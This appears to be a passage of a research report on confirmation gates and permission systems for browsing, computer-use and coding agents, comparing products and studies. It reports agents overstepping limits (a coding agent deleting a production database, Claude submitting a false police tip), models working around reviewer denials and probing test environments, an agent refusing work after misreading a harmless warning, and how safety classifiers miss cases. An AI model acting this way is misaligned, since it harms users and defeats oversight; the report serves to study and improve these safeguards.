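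| GPT-OSS-120B, retail | 0.455 | 0.401 | 0.213 |

POLAR scored higher than the critic with all six models on the airline tasks, but with only one of the six on retail and one on telecom. It scored higher than using no gate in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and task type. Most of the gains were with weaker models, and the two strongest did worse with POLAR than without it on both airline and retail tasks. POLAR's practical advantage over the critic is that it needs no extra model calls when it makes a decision.

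An ablation, in which the researchers switched off parts of the system, makes the airline gains hard to attribute to the search. When they restricted POLAR to exact inverses, the gate refused nearly every write because the airline has none. The score for Qwen3-8B still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Refusing almost everything can raise a score because an agent may still pass a task in which the right outcome is to change nothing. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that POLAR can distinguish good airline writes from bad ones.

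In the retail domain with GPT-OSS-120B, POLAR blocked 150 attempts to return delivered items because it treats a return as having an outside effect. For the same reason, it would have stopped the mistaken headlamp refund, but also the correct one. Across all models and domains, POLAR blocked 1,745 proposals, and nobody has labelled which of them would have done harm.

Part of the problem is what the gate does after it classifies a call. A refund may be impossible to reverse and the customer may still be entitled to it, so the sensible response is to ask her. POLAR has a mode that requests consent instead of refusing, but the researchers withheld its comparative results because their stored records conflict with the figures they first submitted. The published scores therefore test the effect of refusing hard-to-reverse calls, and are much weaker evidence of whether POLAR identifies those calls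 correctly.

### Predicting what a click will do

An agent that uses a website through a browser may have only a few tools, such as one to click and one to type. A click can open a menu or submit an order, and the call looks much the same in both cases because it names a position or an element on the page. So software has to predict the effect from the page.

*From Interaction to Impact* (2024), an Apple study of phone interfaces, sets out what such a prediction should include. Its taxonomy has ten general categories, divided into 35 specific ones. They cover what the user wants, whether the action affects the interface, the user or other people, whether anyone can reverse it, and what reversing it would cause. They also cover what happens if the action runs twice, whether anyone can verify that it ran, and how long the effect lasts. The study treats reversibility and idempotence separately,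 as Trofimov and Novikov do for tool calls.

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, turned the prediction into a task with three possible answers. The input is the current page, the proposed action and a written definition of each risk level. The page can be a screenshot with a box around the target, or a text outline of the buttons and fields. The output is one of three labels:

- SAFE, for an action with no lasting effect, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
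- LOW, for a minor change that the user can reverse and that affects nobody else, such as adding an item to a cart.
- HIGH, for a significant or irreversible action, or one that may affect other people, such as posting the review, scheduling a test drive or deleting an account.

The three levels correspond roughly to read-only calls, reversible writes, and external commitments grouped with destructive deletions. The user chooses whether the agent pauses at LOW or only at HIGH.

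To build the dataset, trained annotators explored 193 real websites for up to an hour each and labelled the actions that changed something. They carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do, and they could revise a label after seeing the result. The dataset contains 4,939 actions, a little over a fifth of them HIGH. The Apple dataset has 1,439 actions from 97 apps or other phone environments.

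Annotators recorded the state-changing actions on each page, and every other action was automatically labelled SAFE, which runs against MCP's cautious defaults. Any write that an annotator overlooked was therefore labelled harmless, and a model trained on the data would learn the same mistake. Three reviewers checked the labels against the written definitions, which should have caught some of these errors.

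Without special training, the frontier models in the study, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3, chose the right label less than 60% of the time and recognised less than 60% of the HIGH actions. These models are now well behind the current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what a model could do today. Training on WebGuard raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read screenshots, from 37% to 80%, and the share of HIGH actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. Performance remained weaker on kinds of website that were absent from the training data, and an agent on the open web will meet many of those.

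### Which labelling error costs more

Overall accuracy does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. Labelling a read as a write makes the agent pause for an unnecessary check, while labelling a write as a read lets the action run without one. Zheng and colleagues argue that a guard should recognise nearly every HIGH action, since even a rate of 95% lets one in twenty through.

Misses also add up over a run. Suppose a task involves three HIGH actions and the guard recognises each one independently. At a 76% recognition rate, it recognises all three in 0.76³, or about 44%, of runs, so more than half the runs contain at least one risky action that nobody checked. At 95%, about 14% of runs still do. Most of these unchecked actions would be what the user wanted, but the guard is meant to catch the ones that aren't.

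A small calculation shows when an uncertain call deserves a check. Let p be the probability that the call is a write, H the average harm from an unchecked write and c the cost of a check. If the check catches every mistake, it is worth making when

p × H > c, or p > c / H

If one write in fifty is wrong and each wrong write costs $100 to fix, the average cost of errors per write, H, is $2. A check that uses 10 cents' worth of someone's attention then pays for itself whenever the chance that a call is a write is above 5%. For an unlabelled tool from an unfamiliar server, the chance will usually be higher than that. This is the main argument for treating unlabelled calls as writes, and it is stronger when the possible harm is a lost database rather than a wrong refund.

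The argument weakens if each needless question makes the check less effective. People who must approve dozens of lookups may stop reading what they approve and so miss mistakes. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent to a sandbox. If a tool has one fixed effect, somebody can inspect it once, establish that it only reads, and record that so later runs don't need to ask. This doesn't work for a database or shell tool, because the next command may do something quite different.

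Software can treat a call as a write without interrupting a person. In Wang and colleagues' system, a small model drafts the steps and a larger one reviews them before the first write. If the software treats an unlabelled read as a write, the only harm is some waiting time. If it mistakes a write for a read, the write runs during drafting, before the larger model has seen it. The cautious default causes little trouble when another program does the checking, and becomes a burden mainly when every doubtful call turns into a question for the user.

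## How browsing and computer-use agents ask before acting

A confirmation gate holds an action until a person approves it. One part of the gate decides which actions need approval, and the other is a program that stops those actions and waits for the answer. In agents that operate a browser or a desktop, different companies sometimes supply the two parts.

### One confirmation from start to finish

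Google's Gemini models can operate a computer through an outside developer's program. The program sends the model screenshots, and the model replies with actions, such as a click at a particular spot. Google also runs a safety system that checks the proposed action and can mark it as allowed, needing confirmation or blocked.

Suppose the agent is looking for a flight and a cookie banner covers the page. The model proposes to click "Accept", and the safety system marks the click as needing confirmation and adds a short explanation. The program shows the user the explanation and asks whether to go ahead. If she agrees, the program clicks and reports her agreement along with the next screenshot. If she refuses, the program must not click. The sample code in Google's *Computer Use*, a developer guide from May 2026, ends the whole run after a refusal, but a developer may instead send the model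 feedback and let it continue.

Google's terms forbid developers to bypass these requests, but only the developer's program can delay the click until the user answers. The May sample code waited for the user to type yes or no. The current sample prints the explanation and continues without waiting, though a comment marks where the developer should ask the user. If a developer copied it unchanged, the program would go ahead each time without asking and send Google confirmation that the user had agreed.

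### Who decides that an action needs approval

Google's safety system uses seven policy categories: payments, changes to sensitive records, messages, new accounts, file changes, consent prompts and legal terms. Developers can also give the model written rules. Google's sample rules require the model to stop and ask before a longer list of actions, including every login.

OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, relied more on the model's training. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be reversed, then trained the model to ask before the risky ones. The model asked in an ordinary chat message, for example saying that it had drafted an email and asking whether to send it. If it did not recognise a step as risky, it did not ask. A second model monitored for suspicious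 behaviour and could pause the task, but its main purpose was to catch hostile websites.

Fixed rules are the third option. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write rules that block particular tools or require the agent to ask first, and it applies those rules before any model reviews the call. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, has a fixed rule to ask for permission before it opens a financial site, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*.

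Instructions planted on a web page might mislead a model, but they can't change a fixed rule about when to ask. The rule still has to detect the action, and typing text can be a write. In Google's older set of commands, the command for entering text presses Enter afterward by default, which submits the form on many pages.

### How OpenAI's gates have changed

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists four safeguards involving the user. Operator asked for approval before significant actions, such as placing an order. It handed the browser to the user for passwords and card details, and took no screenshots while the user typed. It declined some tasks, including banking transactions and decisions on job applications. On sensitive sites, such as email, it ran in "watch mode", which paused the task if the user became inactive or left the page.

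OpenAI merged Operator into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. The rules stayed much the same. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reported that the agent needed active supervision to send an email and would refuse to make a bank transfer. OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT agent* now says the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

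ChatGPT Work has a "cloud browser", which runs on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that a user can start a task and then close her own computer. The task pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Unlike in watch mode, the user does not have to watch the agent, and the article does not mention any such mode.

In July, OpenAI told users to keep to public websites that required no sign-in or payment, but by August Notebookcheck was reporting that the browser could handle logins. When the agent reaches a login page, it stops, and a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing before the agent shows the user a form. The user's password goes directly to the remote browser and is not passed to the agent's model. The site stays signed in until the session expires, so a single login can open an account to many later tasks. Confirmations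 inside the account then have to provide the remaining protection.

OpenAI's agents may now ask for confirmation before bank transfers instead of refusing them. OpenAI's current rules for developers who build their own agents list financial transactions among the actions that need confirmation every time. The cloud browser article gives payments as an example of an action that ChatGPT asks the user to confirm, but it doesn't mention bank transfers, and it warns that ChatGPT may restrict some actions.

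Neowin's *Claude for Chrome can take actions on your behalf within the browser* reported that Anthropic's Chrome extension asked before making purchases when it launched as a research preview. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now lists purchases among the actions Claude may not take under any setting. However, the extension's Chrome Web Store listing still tells users that Claude will ask before making a purchase. The guide is more detailed, but a user who has read only the listing will expect a question at the checkout, and Claude may refuse instead.

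### When the question comes

Under Google's sample rules, the model does all the preparation before asking the user to confirm. To send money, it opens the payment page, enters the recipient and the amount, and stops before clicking the final "Send" button. The user can then check the completed form. If the model asked at the start, the user would have to approve an action before its details were known.

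OpenAI's developer rules also have the agent ask just before a risky action, but they count typing sensitive data into a form as sending it. A web page can transmit what someone types before anyone presses a button, so the commit point for a home address or a medical detail comes before the agent types it. When it asks, the agent should tell the user what data it will share, who will receive it and why. Google's sample rules also require permission to reveal identifiers such as card numbers, but in their money-transfer example the agent fills in the recipient's details before it asks.

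The page may change after the user approves a click but before the agent makes it. To guard against this, the program in one example from OpenAI's guide to computer use approves a click only if it lands inside one particular control. Just before clicking, it looks up the control's position again and raises an error if the control has moved. Google's sample rules only tell the model to get the latest screen after a confirmation.

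Asking before each action is harder when an agent operates a computer by writing code, as OpenAI now recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model. One script can contain dozens of clicks, including several writes, and a gate that checks only the script has to approve or refuse them together. OpenAI's demonstration asks the user to approve each script before it runs. The company calls this approach conservative and tells developers to enforce the rules inside the functions that the script calls. The script then runs until it reaches, for example, the function that submits an order, and the user sees the approval request at that point. This works only if the script has no other way to submit an order.

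Agents can also ask about several actions at once. OpenAI's rules allow one question to cover a group of risky actions if all of them are imminent and well defined, but forbid including unclear future steps. The older version of Claude's side panel in Chrome asks for broader approval. In its manual mode, Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and describes its general approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works on its own within those limits, though it still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The user may approve the plan without knowing which record Claude will change.

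### After a no, or no answer

If the user refuses an action, the program should not run it and should tell the model so. OpenAI's rules require the program to tell the model what did and did not happen before the task continues. This matters most when the program has stopped partway through a batch of actions, because a model without that information may treat the whole batch as done and report a booking that doesn't exist.

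The agent may also look for another way to reach the same goal. When its own safety check blocks an action in automatic mode, Claude in Chrome looks for a safer route or asks the user. An alternative is not always safer, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a run inside the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The software blocked this and asked the user what to do.

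Agents also need a rule for what to do when the user doesn't respond. The cloud browser waits. Claude Code can also run unattended, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that such runs now start in manual mode, where the software denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up another way to approve it. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that ChatGPT agent could sometimes go ahead when the user did not respond to a request for feedback, although checking out a shopping cart still needed the user's input. Going ahead is reasonable when the question is which of two restaurants to look up first, but an agent should treat no response as a refusal when it is about to make an external commitment.

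### What users and developers can switch off

Claude Code has the most elaborate permission settings. The user picks a mode, which determines who, if anyone, reviews an action before it runs.

| Mode | What happens before an action runs |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user approves most file edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands run without a question inside the project folder; the user approves most other actions |
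| Plan | Claude can research, but in most sessions it cannot edit the project until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | A second model reviews actions in place of the user |
| Don't ask | The software denies any call that would have needed a question |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs without review |

The "accept edits" mode also lets the agent delete files without asking. Anthropic recommends this mode to programmers who would rather review changes afterward, in an editor or with Git. That is sensible for edits to files that Git tracks, but if the agent deletes an untracked file and nobody has a copy, the programmer can't recover it when reviewing the changes.

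Auto mode became the default on individual and Team plans in August 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in it on every plan. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other apps. The second model blocks actions it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The user's own blocking rules apply in every mode, including bypass.

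Claude in Chrome has manual, automatic and "skip" modes. Anthropic's guide describes skip mode as one where Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing automatically checks its actions. According to the same guide, Claude needs explicit permission in every mode before it changes permission settings, grants authorizations or enters potentially sensitive information. These statements can't both be completely true, so it is safer to assume that Claude won't ask in skip mode, even before those actions.

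Google lets developers disable some of its policy categories. In its example, a developer turns off the category for file changes so that an agent can archive old logs. The safety system may still ask for confirmation afterward, so Google tells developers to keep the code that handles these requests. Google's scan of screenshots for planted instructions is off unless the developer turns it on.

OpenAI separates access to a website from approval of an action. Even if a user allows the cloud browser to visit every site, which OpenAI advises against, ChatGPT will still ask before a payment. Connected apps, such as an email account linked to ChatGPT, have looser controls. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels: ask every time, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow everything. The account-wide menu doesn't include the last level, but users may be able to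 choose it for a single app.

Approval prompts often include an option to be asked less in future. ChatGPT's approval card for connected apps can include a button that approves the current action and all later low-risk ones. In Chrome, Claude offers "Allow all for this website" beside "Allow this time only", and a prompt in Claude Code can include the option to approve a command and switch to auto mode. These options make the agent much less tiresome to use, but a user who only wants to get past one prompt can end up deciding how hundreds of later actions are handled.

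### Which actions each product gates

The table covers the rules for particular kinds of action. In Claude's manual mode, the user also approves other actions. The ChatGPT column combines the cloud browser with the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes the desktop browser's confirmations.

| Action | Google's built-in policies | OpenAI's rules for developers | ChatGPT's browsers | Claude in Chrome |
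|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Confirm or block | Confirm every time | Confirm | Prohibited |
| Message | Restricted | Confirm every time | Confirm | No specific rule |
| Form submission | No category of its own | Confirm every time | Confirm if it shares personal data or makes a commitment | Permission to enter sensitive data |
| Deletion | Restricted | Confirm every time | Confirm | Prohibited if permanent |
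| Login | No category of its own | The user's original request can be enough | The user enters the password | No specific rule beyond the one for sensitive data |
| Accepting terms | Restricted | Not listed | Confirm if it creates a legal commitment | Not listed |

Here, "restricted" means that the agent must ask before acting or leave the step to the user. OpenAI's developer rules also include a stricter level, at which the user must perform the step. This level applies to the final step of a password change and to bypassing a browser's security warning.

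Surprisingly, the Claude in Chrome guide does not prohibit sending messages or require permission for it in every mode, even though an email to the wrong person is a classic external commitment. In automatic mode, the decision depends on Claude's safety check, which looks for problems such as leaked data and planted instructions and could miss a wrong date in an email. Anthropic does advise users to stay close, or return to manual approval, when Claude sends messages in their name.

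None of these lists includes adding an item to a shopping cart, choosing one search result over another or deciding that a search has gone far enough. Leaving these steps ungated is reasonable, but the mistake in the headlamp example was a choice of this kind. If the customer had sent her own browser agent to the shop's website, it could have made the same mistake without triggering a gate. Under OpenAI's rules, it would then have asked before submitting the return, but it would have asked about the wrong order.

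The lists also omit failures to act. If a user asks an agent to cancel a free trial before Friday and the agent wrongly concludes that it has done so, there is no write to hold for confirmation. OpenAI's guide advises developers to check the outcome of a run instead of relying on the model's final answer, which would catch this mistake in time if the check came before Friday.

### Payments

A payment can have its own gate because the user can make it instead of the agent. The simplest arrangement is for the agent to hand the checkout page to the user. Operator filled the cart and then asked the user to enter her card details. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to handle card data or make purchases, so the user has to complete the checkout herself. The cloud browser can make payments after the user confirms in the chat, but OpenAI warns that it does not support every transaction and that the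 user may have to finish some herself.

A handover gives the user better evidence than a question in the chat, because she sees the shop's own checkout page, with the items, the delivery address and the total. A question in the chat gives her the agent's description of that page, which will repeat any mistake the agent made in reading it. However, a handover requires her to be present.

With a spending limit, the user doesn't have to be present when the agent makes a purchase. She sets a maximum in advance, and a wallet or card company declines anything above it, regardless of what the agent has concluded. The limit caps her loss but doesn't ensure that any particular purchase is right. In the earlier example of an agent that overspent on a flight and a hotel, a card limit could have blocked the hotel payment. That would have kept the agent within its budget but left the traveller with a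 non-refundable flight and no hotel.

Signed mandates let a shop or bank check that the buyer approved a purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol for this purpose in September 2025. In its original design, the buyer signs a statement of approval with a cryptographic key, so any later change to it can be detected. If she is present, she signs the final cart, with its items and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs instructions in advance, which can include a maximum price.

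The cloud browser asks for approval in the chat, and Anthropic's extension leaves the purchase to the user. OpenAI's article on the browser and Anthropic's guide to the extension don't describe spending limits or signed mandates. A signed mandate would be stronger evidence than a chat message if the buyer and the shop later disagreed about what the buyer had approved, but it wouldn't make the buyer any more likely to notice a mistake, such as the wrong size in the cart, before signing.

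## How well confirmation requests work

A confirmation request prevents harm only if the agent asks before the harmful action, the person reading the request notices the problem, and the action cannot take effect by a route that skips confirmation. Developers have published many figures on whether agents ask. There is much less evidence on whether people notice problems, and much of the evidence on actions that skip confirmation comes from accidents.

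### How often agents ask

OpenAI tests whether its models ask for confirmation before risky actions. It reports recall, the share of cases needing confirmation in which the model asked for it. For Operator, OpenAI used 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action in its policy. OpenAI published later results in its update on a version of Operator built on its o3 model, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

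| Agent or model | Date | Overall or general actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| Operator with o3 | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The general rate has barely changed in fifteen months, and small differences between the rows mean little. When OpenAI remeasured the o3 version of Operator in July 2025, it got 92.1%, down from 94%. It also called ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. Scores for payments and important messages are consistently close to 100%, which is encouraging because mistakes in these external commitments can do the most harm.

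A miss in these tests is a listed action that the model takes without asking. Needless questions don't lower the score, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI tracked "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" separately when it tested GPT-5.4 Thinking. Recall also doesn't measure whether the agent asked about the right thing. The shop's agent in the headlamp example would score 100% because it asked before all three of its writes, even though it named the wrong order in one of its questions.

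OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a harder test that counts bad outcomes. The models worked in email, messaging, sales and similar applications, on tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran the test with and without its confirmation policy, a written instruction on when the model should stop for approval.

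| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut the older model's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. It made much less difference to Astra, which avoided most of them even without it. Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions with the policy was still 4.3%, whereas the earlier tests found perfect scores for financial transactions. These results don't conflict, because the models and tasks differ, but they suggest that a model can learn to ask before an obvious payment and still fail to recognize that an unclear instruction doesn't authorize one.

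### How misses add up over a task

Skipped questions add up over a task, as missed HIGH actions did in WebGuard. If an agent asks with probability r at each of n commit points, independently, the chance that it skips at least one question is

1 − rⁿ

| Chance of asking each time | 3 commit points | 5 commit points | 10 commit points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 17% | 27% | 46% |
| 95% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
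| 99% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

An agent that asks for confirmation before 95% of its writes will skip at least one request in about two out of five tasks with ten writes. Most of the skipped requests would have been about correct writes. If one write in fifty is wrong, a task with ten writes contains 0.2 wrong writes on average. The agent skips the request for 5% of those, so it makes about one wrong write per hundred tasks without asking.

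The true figure could be much higher, because the calculation assumes that the agent is no more likely to skip the confirmation request when the action is wrong. An agent that has misunderstood what a command will delete may skip the request because of that same misunderstanding. In a separate test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model undo its own changes after a long run in a folder where a simulated user had also been working. The model preserved the user's work only 57% of the time. A model that mistakes the user's edits for its own has no reason to request confirmation before discarding them.

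### Agents with nobody to ask

In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when they have no person to consult. They built working imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Docs and Drive and gave agents 44 tasks. Twenty-four were safety tasks, in which the agent could do harm, for example by forwarding confidential figures or deleting protected emails. Software compared the databases before and after each run. An agent that made harmful changes scored below zero, and one that did nothing scored zero.

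Given full instructions for using the services and a list of safety rules, the agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs on the safety tasks, depending on the model and the software running it. Li and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke violations, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary office work. They tested models from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models have since overtaken these. More capable models were not consistently safer. Among the six models tested on the same software, Opus 4.6 completed the most ordinary tasks but tied for the highest unsafe rate, 23%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, 7%, partly because it refused to work in 39 runs after misreading a harmless warning.

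Some of the violations would be hard to catch with a simple question. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared a whole folder, including confidential contracts, in a single call. A user asked only "Share this folder?" would not have learned about the contracts. In another task, a legal document contained an instruction not to amend any contracts until the client had been notified. In one setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the instruction, dismissed it as an attempt to override its task and changed all five contracts. An agent that has dismissed such an instruction may not mention it in a confirmation request.

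### How often people notice

OpenAI tested an early version of Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses. Operator made 13 troublesome mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes, while the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI credits confirmations with most of a roughly 90% cut in the risk from such mistakes, but it does not show the calculation. The figure is close to the 92% rate at which Operator asks for confirmation. If OpenAI derived the 90% figure from that rate, it assumed that users stop almost every mistake the agent shows them.

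A controlled study by Anthropic gives reason to doubt that people reliably refuse dangerous commands when asked for confirmation. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code, which asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The classifier model that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

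The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a programmer working on a real database might read more carefully. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and a refund on the wrong order is much harder to spot. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Even if careful users do three times as well as these testers, they will approve more than half of the dangerous commands they see.

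If people miss this much, making the agent ask more often helps very little. The share of bad actions that a gate stops is roughly the chance that the agent asks multiplied by the chance that the person objects. With GPT-5.5's general asking rate of 94% and the testers' objection rate of 13.6%, that share is 12.8%. Raising the asking rate to 100% would add less than one percentage point, while doubling the objection rate would double the share. However, the two rates come from different products, and a shopper who sees a single question about her own money may be far more alert than a programmer reviewing the fiftieth command of the day.

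Statistics from everyday use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% given in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and may have picked different modes for different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than in manual mode, the share containing harm will be lower in auto mode even if the agent does as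 much damage.

### Approval fatigue and the proposed remedies

The main objection to frequent prompts is that they train people to click yes. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. In its controlled study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

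Users also switch the prompts off, so prompting too often can end up protecting nobody. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

One remedy is to ask for confirmation less often, as auto mode does. An early version of auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, but Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorize overwriting the project's history. Anthropic warns that the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

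Asking less often won't make people attentive unless the content of the question improves too. Even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to build up, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

Another remedy is to ask the user to approve a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently read plans and think about them. But they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. A plan also leaves out details. The headlamp customer would have been right to approve a plan to "refund the broken headlamp", and the agent would still have picked the wrong order.

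A preview of the effect addresses that problem by showing the person what will change instead of the command or an order number. It might list the names of the files that will become public, or show the $60 that will go to her credit card for the headlamp she bought in January. Seeing that, the headlamp customer might well have remembered that the broken one arrived in March. Claude Code already gives its classifier some information of this kind, which a person could use too. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the classifier sees the project's current state, so it can tell what the command would reset.

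The preview should be generated from the records, as a shop's checkout page is, and not from the agent's description of them. Previews seem the most promising of the three remedies, but the argument for them is based on reasoning about what people need to know. Anthropic's study did not compare different ways of presenting the same action.

### Actions that never meet a gate

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that one call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups together. The deletion took nine seconds, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, and the last remaining backup was three months old.

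The agent was under written instructions never to run a destructive command without the user's approval. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy and hadn't checked. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway's interface did not require confirmation or check which environment the call would affect. Railway also kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data.

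The agent's "confession" is weak evidence of why it made the call, since a model can give a plausible account of its action even when that account is false. If the confession is accurate, though, the written rule failed because it depended on the agent knowing what it was about to destroy. A check at Railway's interface would not have depended on that, but some forms of check would still have done little. Many services ask users to type the name of whatever they are deleting, which slows down a distracted person, but an agent can supply the name itself. A request sent to a person through a separate channel is harder for the agent to satisfy by itself.

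Crane later said that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reported that the restoration was apparently complete and that Railway was extending its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Such a delay makes a deletion nearly reversible, provided somebody notices in time and can cancel it. It protects the customer even if the agent never asks for confirmation or nobody reads the prompt.

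A confirmation request can also fail because nobody is there to answer it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model found a form for tips and wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

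According to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Anthropic had prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything with destructive consequences. The list did not expressly rule out submitting forms, so it did not prevent the false tip, which was an external commitment. Because the test was automated, no user was waiting to approve each form.

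Anthropic disclosed the tip in an October report on unintended actions, along with a case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. According to the Los Angeles Times, most of the reported behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction.

An agent can treat a gate's refusal as an obstacle to work around. OpenAI tested this by starting runs just after an automatic reviewer had denied an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3%, it exploited a weakness in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did neither. When an ordinary error message or content restriction blocked the agent instead, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes in these runs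 were mostly low, but an agent that routinely works around errors can also work around a gate whose refusal looks like an error.

The software around a model affects what the model can do. Li and colleagues counted direct network calls that they regarded as attempts to probe the test environment. GPT-5.4 made 1,471 of these calls in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, and 25 in OpenClaw, which allowed only six shell commands by default. A confirmation gate on an email tool offers little protection if the agent can also reach the mail server from a command line.

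### What accidents reveal about frequency

Case reports can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar runs ended well or how many failures went unreported. PocketOS became news because its founder wrote about losing his company's data. Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the July submission on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. Dramatic losses are likely to be overrepresented, and small mistakes that nobody notices will be missing.

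The number of runs searched is useful only if those runs resemble the ones of interest. In a separate review, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet during evaluations and found four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is fewer than one in 100 million, but all four came from evaluations built by one outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The rate among runs with that error must have been far higher.

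A low rate per response can mean a much higher rate per run. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, puts attempts to get around restrictions at under 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a long run can contain a hundred of them. If the attempts were spread evenly, a rate just under 0.01% would mean that almost one such run in a hundred contained an attempt. The reported rate also excludes any attempts that the monitoring system failed to recognise.

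The number of blocked actions also doesn't show how much harm a gate prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial by the classifier, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the early version's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial. To estimate how often agents make harmful writes without asking, a company would need to log every write in ordinary use and have people check a random sample, including those that nobody complained about.

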